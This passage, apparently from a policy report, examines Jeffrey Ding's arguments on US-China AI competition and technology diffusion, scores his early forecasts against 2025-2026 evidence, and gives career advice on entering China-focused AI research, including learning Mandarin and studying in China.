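He also questioned the idea that a country should refuse any deal from which its rival gains more. Suppose Germany can join a project that would be worth 10 points to China and 8 to Germany. If these were the only two countries and Germany cared only about the gap between them, it would refuse, because joining would leave it 2 points behind. But if Germany refuses, Britain may take its place and get the 8 points. China still gets 10 and Germany gets nothing, so Germany ends up 10 points behind instead of 2. Refusing is therefore a mistake even for a country that cares only about the gap. Ding, who credits the idea to his doctoral supervisor, applied the same numbers to a cancer project between China and the United States. He thought American policymakers would turn it down because they saw only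 two players.

The argument assumes that someone else could replace the Americans. That is plausible for cancer research, but much less so for the best AI chips. The Berlin think tank MERICS judged in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that China still could not match the quality of American-designed chips. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) lists a January 2026 Chinese report that called the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI processors, a strategic chokepoint caused by export controls. If other suppliers could easily have replaced the Americans, there would have been no shortage. So Ding's example supports joint medical research better than it supports selling chips.

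### Invention and diffusion

Ding thought that if AI is a competition at all, it is over who can best absorb advances from abroad and spread them, a process economists call diffusion. He later made this the argument of his book.

The main example in Ding's London talk was the late nineteenth century, when the United States and Germany overtook Britain in industry. He gave more credit to American machine tools than to the new industries historians often cite, such as electricity, chemicals and steel, which he said took a very long time to spread and probably did little for productivity until after 1914. The machine tools were lathes and milling machines that cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles and firearms. For a modern Chinese equivalent, he suggested the "industrial internet", which connects factory machines so that manufacturers can, for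 example, predict when one will need maintenance. Most commentators ignored the subject because it was dull, but Xi Jinping and Angela Merkel both attended the signing when a Chinese state-owned company and Siemens agreed to work together on it.

The same reasoning led Ding to defend American laboratories in China. In 2019 the investor Peter Thiel had attacked Google for working there. Ding had tracked Chinese doctoral students who held fellowships at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and found that many later moved to the United States to work at Microsoft or at companies such as Facebook and Snapchat. He also valued the laboratories as a way for Americans to learn about and adopt other people's inventions.

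Ding compares AI to electricity because both are general-purpose technologies, which change many industries over decades. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, May 2026), he writes that his book confirmed this slow pace for more than ten such technologies. He adds that electrification took decades to change armed forces, mainly through transport, communications and logistics.

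### Ding's judgements in late 2026

Ding's estimates are now old enough to check. The research and adoption figures below come from China AI Dispatch, a newsletter that republishes other people's statistics, so they deserve less trust than the rest.

| Ding in 2018 and 2019 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads overall and China isn't poised to overtake | The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones | Right about the order, but "half as capable" would now mislead |
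| Catching up in AI hardware may take China a long time, if it happens at all | MERICS still rates Chinese AI chips below American designs | Right so far |
| Computing power is an important lever of influence | The United States has more of it, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants to lock in the lead | Right |
| American research is better, though China publishes more | Chinese institutions took 44% of the top 50 places at ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2026, and American ones 32% | Probably out of date |
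| Waymo and Cruise are "lapping the field" in self-driving cars | General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, while Baidu runs driverless taxis in Chinese cities | Wrong about Cruise |
| China has nothing on the level of DeepMind or OpenAI | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build models that compete internationally | Out of date |
| What matters is who spreads AI through the economy | AI use among Chinese industrial companies rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025 | Undecided |

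Self-driving cars are harder to judge than the table suggests. An automated news digest, Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), reports that cars using Huawei's driving system have covered 10 billion kilometres. But that system assists a human driver, so the distance is better evidence of Chinese sales than of anyone catching up with Waymo.

When Ding said in 2019 that China had no DeepMind or OpenAI, he meant laboratories for which profits and share prices hardly mattered, a description OpenAI itself no longer fits. The closest Chinese equivalent was DeepSeek, which a hedge-fund manager founded in 2023 and funded himself, with AGI as its declared aim. But ETO reports that by May 2026 China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a USD 45 billion financing round for the company. Moonshot AI looks more like an ordinary startup. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm*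 (2026) reports that the company was raising USD 1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of USD 18 billion.

### The case that Ding underrates China

In 2018 Ding's best-known opponent was Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China. In his book *AI Superpowers*, Lee started from a similar premise but judged China's position to be much stronger. He argued that the age of discovery in AI was giving way to an age of implementation, in which abundant data and tenacious entrepreneurs would matter more than elite researchers. In a report, Lee and Paul Triolo also used the number of mobile phone users as a measure of data, and added that Chinese consumers made fifty times as many mobile payments as Americans.

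Ding agreed about implementation but not about who would be good at it. He told Wiblin that better face recognition, for instance, might do far less for an economy than better manufacturing or logistics. He was also unsure how much hard work mattered. Investors kept telling him that Chinese entrepreneurs worked harder, but he had also heard of employees who stayed from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, and spent two of those hours watching television.

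Lee's side of the argument has better evidence now. The Chinese government has made diffusion an explicit goal. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes an "AI+ Initiative", first outlined in 2024, which aims to embed AI in every sector and defines it as a general-purpose technology, as Ding does. Chinese companies also release many of their best models openly, so a factory can download one and adapt it. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues attended the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and found an industry working around its shortage of computing power (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). MERICS thinks Chinese models may well be good enough for industrial and military use in the long run, even if they never catch up.

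This is awkward for Ding because it follows from his own theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. If he is right, a country with slightly worse models in far more factories could come out ahead.

Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", in that it is worse at spreading technologies than at developing them. In his reply to Anthropic, he points out that China has cloud-computing giants like Alibaba, but that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also cites his own forthcoming paper, which finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between military and civilian industry.

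The cloud figure is good evidence about the past, but it concerns an older technology, and "AI+" is aimed at this weakness. The adoption figures in the table seem to show the policy working. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over*, they come from the research firm IDC by way of China's central planning ministry, which has an interest in reporting success. Since adoption rose fivefold in one year, many of these companies have probably only begun to use AI. Ding told Wiblin in 2019 that a proper comparison would measure both how many industries use AI and how deeply. Neither the cloud figure nor the IDC figure measures both, so it is too early to say whether the deficit is closing.

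### The case that AI will spread faster

Anthropic's paper challenges a different part of Ding's view. The company described two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and another in which China is about even with America and authoritarian governments set the rules. It argued that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years", and that if Chinese models were close to American ones, China would lead in adoption.

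In his ChinAI reply, Ding compares these beliefs to religious dogma. He has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and jokes that it is always "two years away from being two years away". He admits that AI could break the historical pattern if it speeds up its own development, but doubts that organisations can change so quickly. His evidence is OpenAI's account of building a software product without any handwritten code. The team's three engineers had to switch from writing code to designing the environments in which AI agents work, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. Ding asks how long the same adjustment would take across an economy or an army, given that this team was so small.

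If AI changes the balance of power only after ten years or more, export controls look worse, because Chinese companies would have both the time and a reason to develop their own chips. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) reports that in April a Chinese vice premier called for breakthroughs along the whole chain of core technologies, and suggests that this push for self-reliance helps to explain why China wasn't importing Nvidia's H200 chips. But Chinese governments wanted home-grown technology long before the controls, so the controls can't be the only cause of this push.

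A reader who admired Ding's book commented below his reply that Ding had dismissed the possibility of very rapid progress, except in a single sentence. The criticism seems fair. Missed forecasts since 2017 are no reason to expect slow progress now, when models can do far more than they could then. The OpenAI example also supports either side, since three people did build a product without writing any of its code. Software can spread much faster than electrical wiring, as Wiblin pointed out in 2019.

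Ding's history is most convincing about productivity and military logistics, where thousands of organisations have to change how they work. It is much less convincing about computer security, because a small team with a good enough model could find flaws in other people's systems without anyone else having to adopt anything. Ding answers this partly in a footnote. He isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that when Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic's Mythos model, many of Mozilla's systems turned out to be fairly well protected. But he calls Mythos a wake-up call, and grants "some validity" to Anthropic's claim that the Chinese government would get early access to a model like it.

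## Learning to do this research

When Ding spoke to Wiblin in 2019, many people wanted to do work like Ding's, but few knew how to start. Wiblin's organisation, 80,000 Hours, had published an article recommending "China specialist" as a career. Wiblin admitted that some readers had taken the advice and then struggled to work out what to do next, and he thought 80,000 Hours was partly to blame.

Ding did little to recruit others to the field. In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host, Perry, appealed for more people to study the subject, and Ding agreed. In the conversation that Wiblin and Harris published, Ding took the demand for his newsletter as a sign of high demand for such work, and guessed that many companies were hiring. The newsletter's readership is evidence that people want to read this kind of research, but not that anyone will pay others to do it.

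### Whether to learn Mandarin

Ding told Wiblin that the first thing to consider is the language. Some people he knew had taken intensive courses at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Others had spent little time on Mandarin but were very good at drawing together the best English-language analysis. He thought both approaches could work.

Ding advised people who already knew some Mandarin, felt strongly about learning it or liked languages to learn as much as they could, especially if they wanted to study Chinese technology. Others could read all the best English work, decide which Chinese document they needed and have it translated. He was "a little bit agnostic" between the two approaches but warned of a trade-off.

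Learning Mandarin mostly takes time. The US State Department's language school allows about 2,200 hours of classes for an English speaker to reach a professional level, which is well over a year of full-time study. Someone else could read a great deal of English-language analysis in that time.

When Ding gave this advice, translating documents in bulk required an institution. CSET, where he was an affiliate, was trying to build what he called an "industrial scale pipeline" for it. Now anyone can get a readable translation of a Chinese white paper in minutes, so there is much less reason to learn Mandarin just to read such documents. But reading them in translation also gives a researcher less of an advantage, because everyone else can do it too.

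Mandarin is still very useful for finding the right documents. Ding gets many of his leads from friends' posts and group chats, and a translation tool doesn't help someone who isn't in those chats. Knowing Mandarin also helps a reader catch translation mistakes, since a fluent translation can reverse the meaning of a sentence without looking wrong. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can ask a second model to check the first one's translation, which should catch some errors, though both models may make the same mistake.

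A middle course is to learn enough Chinese to correct a machine translation, which takes less than translating from scratch. When Wiblin asked Ding whether he was fluent, Ding said he was fluent enough to correct what Google Translate gave him. For most people starting in 2026, that looks like a sensible target because it lets them check a doubtful sentence against the original without first spending years on the language. Anyone who wants to interview Chinese engineers or officials will need much more.

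### Choosing a subject

Wiblin worried that "China specialist" was almost too broad a category to give advice about. Ding dealt with this by covering few subjects but several countries. AI suited him because it is broad but still gave him a reason not to study everything about China. He had worked for Hong Kong's Legislative Council and seen the Occupy Central democracy movement up close in 2014. But when large protests returned to Hong Kong in 2019, he deliberately stayed out of the debate, because without limits the work would become "completely untenable".

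Ding told Wiblin that a China specialist also has to learn about Russia, Southeast Asia and the United States. He gave privacy as an example in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. He said discussions of privacy in China are mostly about keeping people's financial data from leaking and protecting consumers from companies, and much less about protection from government surveillance. But analysts who look only at China, he said, can come to think that privacy violations happen nowhere else. He recommended Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, which he said shows how extensively big companies and security agencies violate privacy in the United States.

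Ding also advised people to read the general academic literature in their field. About half his work was on Chinese AI and the other half on technology and competition between great powers, and he felt lucky to have that mix. Each half informed the other. For example, his interest in China's industrial internet connected with his reading on the history of American machine tools.

A researcher who starts with a historical pattern risks noticing only the Chinese cases that fit it. Ding may have done this himself, since his doubts about how fast AI can spread rely heavily on the history of electricity and similar technologies. Reading more history won't correct this unless it includes historians who disagree with one another.

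### Choosing an audience

Ding thought people could apply the ChinAI model to "basically every domain". He had considered doing it for Chinese research on international relations, which appears in Chinese journals, blogs and WeChat accounts. He also suggested cybersecurity and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

When Wiblin asked what Americans knew too little about, Ding also named how the Chinese public thinks about technology. He said that people use the term "techno-nationalism" for competition between states, and that much of his own research was at that level, so individuals' views were often overlooked. This gap is harder to fill by translation than the others, because public opinion is spread across millions of posts, some of which censors have removed, while a government plan is one document with a known author. A translator who picks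 ten posts could make the public seem to believe almost anything. Surveys and interviews would be better evidence, but they require different skills.

The audience for such work can be very small. Ding had tried a ChinAI podcast, aimed at about fifty government officials who wanted to study AI policy in depth. He told Wiblin that if fifty people think you have something interesting to say, it may be worth working out how to say it well. He had kept a blog since his first year at university, and saw a newsletter as a blog sent directly to the people most interested in it.

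Wiblin asked whether there were already too many newsletters. Ding partly agreed, but pointed out that people had said the same about podcasts and new ones kept appearing. The concern is more serious now for newsletters on Chinese AI, because ETO, ASPI and AI Safety in China all cover some of the same topics as ChinAI, and readers can translate articles themselves. A newcomer would probably do better with a subject nobody else covers, and would have to offer good selection and explanation as well as translation.

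### How Ding got in

Ding was born in Shanghai and moved to Iowa City when he was three. His parents had come to the United States for graduate school. He went back every two or three years to see his grandparents, and later spent a semester at Peking University.

Ding's interest in China came from high-school debating. American debaters argue over one resolution for a year, and when the topic was space exploration, almost every debate involved competition with China. He then studied Chinese foreign policy in Africa for a master's degree at Oxford. A student group there brought together doctoral students in machine learning and people with no technical background to work on socially useful projects, and Ding got hooked on the technology. GovAI then advertised for interns.

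Ding told Wiblin that he didn't know how far others could apply his experience, because it was "a series of like random lucky opportunities". The timing was lucky, but he could answer the advertisement because he already read Chinese and had learned something about machine learning. Other people can aim for that combination, though his early start in the language is much harder to copy. His advice to learn Mandarin if you "have some of the language already" fits his own case well but is less useful to a twenty-year-old beginner.

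Ding's Chinese descent has brought him both trust and suspicion. At Peking University, people held his Chinese to a higher standard than that of his friends who looked "more American". But people in China also treated him as something of an insider and trusted him with more information. In the United States, his background gave him some credibility as what he called a "China whisperer", but he said generals he briefed would greet him as the Chinese influence campaign in person.

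He thought his background also helped him in a simpler way. He said, half joking, that much of his work on Chinese views of privacy and AI ethics consists of saying that Chinese people are human too. People of other backgrounds can also remember this, but he thought it came more easily to someone who might understand both sides.

### Employers and courses

Ding named several places where people did this work. DigiChina, led by Graham Webster at the think tank New America, translated Chinese government policies and technical standards, and Ding had done some of the translations. It has since moved to Stanford University. CSET still studies Chinese technology, and its offshoot ETO runs Scout. GovAI left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, and the institute closed in 2024. GovAI has since run three-month fellowships for people entering AI governance,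 which are probably the closest equivalent to the internship that started Ding's career.

80,000 Hours later narrowed its advice from China specialism in general to careers in AI safety and governance that involve China. This change addresses Wiblin's complaint about breadth, but it directs more people to the part of the field where Ding and others were already working.

For people who didn't want to spend long in China, Ding recommended the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, which offered a year in Washington and an optional second year in Nanjing. He also mentioned the University of California, Oxford's China centre and London's School of Oriental and African Studies, which he thought had one of the best libraries on China.

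Fewer American colleges now teach Chinese, a first step towards this research. The college association AAC&U reports that total foreign-language enrolments fell by 16.6 per cent between the Modern Language Association's censuses of 2016 and 2021, about twice as fast as overall student numbers. The number of Chinese programmes fell by 105, according to Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023). Advanced teaching held up better, and Pinyin.info's *US postsecondary enrollments in Chinese trending down* counts 54 institutions with Chinese at graduate level in 2021, two more than in 2009. These figures predate today's language models, so better machine translation can't explain the fall, though it may well have discouraged students since.

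### Going to China

The number of Americans studying in China has fallen much further. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) gives the number who studied there for academic credit each year:

| Academic year | American students in China |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 |

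The pandemic explains the collapse but not the weak recovery, because Americans have gone back to studying abroad in general. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) reports that 313,824 Americans studied abroad in 2024/25, 5 per cent more than the year before.

The Chinese government wants more young Americans to visit. Ng (2026), in *Should young Americans study in China?*, reports that Xi Jinping invited 100,000 of them to come for study and exchanges over five years. He had set a target of 50,000 in 2023, and the state news agency Xinhua says China reached it early, in 2026. This is compatible with the low Open Doors counts because many of these visits are very short. According to *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a group that the US-China Education Trust (USCET) convened, the programmes China launched in 2023 mainly offer introductory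 trips of one to three weeks, which won't directly produce more experts.

Short stays may have other benefits. Ding told Wiblin about a 2014 study by the political scientist Calvert Jones, who surveyed American students before and after they studied abroad (in China, as Ding remembered it). The students came back prouder of being American but less willing to accept a conflict between the two countries. Ding didn't know whether a longer stay would have the same effect.

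Money is one obstacle for someone who wants to stay long enough to become an expert. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts*, a September 2026 article, says the US government has kept the Fulbright programme in China suspended since 2020. Boren Awards and Critical Language Scholarships, which also paid for study there, are suspended in mainland China too. Cuts at the Department of Education have gutted language fellowships and regional studies centres at home. Chinese funding is available, but the US-China Education Trust (USCET) finds that many students are understandably reluctant to take it.

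Students also fear that spending time in China will keep them from getting a security clearance, and so from a career in the US government. USCET calls this a widespread perception and wants agencies to state clearly that study in China doesn't disqualify anyone. But the group also mentions longer waits for applicants who have studied there, and a long wait can be enough to lose someone a job. Agencies that need people with experience of China say they are struggling to recruit them. Clearances matter much less to people who work at a university, as Ding does, or at a think tank that doesn't handle classified information.

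The physical risk is small but serious. Two American academics who travelled to China for their work are now on the State Department's list of the wrongfully detained, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, though the vast majority of students have no trouble. Chinese intelligence agents have approached some American students and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. AI is probably a riskier subject than most. USCET's working group studied the social sciences and humanities, and found that universities' strictest rules on China come from worries about leaking technology. Those worries apply much more to someone who asks Chinese engineers about chips or military uses of AI than to a historian.

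Some of the restrictions affect even people who don't travel to China. Laws in some American states have led public universities to cancel study trips and even ban orders of books and datasets from China. A student at one of these universities who follows Ding's advice to work from Chinese texts could find that the library can't buy them.

The US-China Education Trust (USCET) predicts a critical shortage of China experts within a decade, as people with long experience in China retire without successors. That could leave more senior posts open to those who start now, but only if governments and universities keep funding them. The trust promotes exchanges with China, so it has an interest in making this warning. Its director, Rosie Levine, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article with Rush Doshi, so the article isn't independent support.

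A record number of Americans studied in Taiwan in 2024/25. Levine and Doshi argue that studying there can't fully replace access to China's own economy and society. Their objection is strong for someone planning fieldwork on Chinese factories or local government, but weaker for someone who mainly wants to read Chinese writing on AI. That person can learn the language in Taipei and then get used to the mainland's simplified characters.
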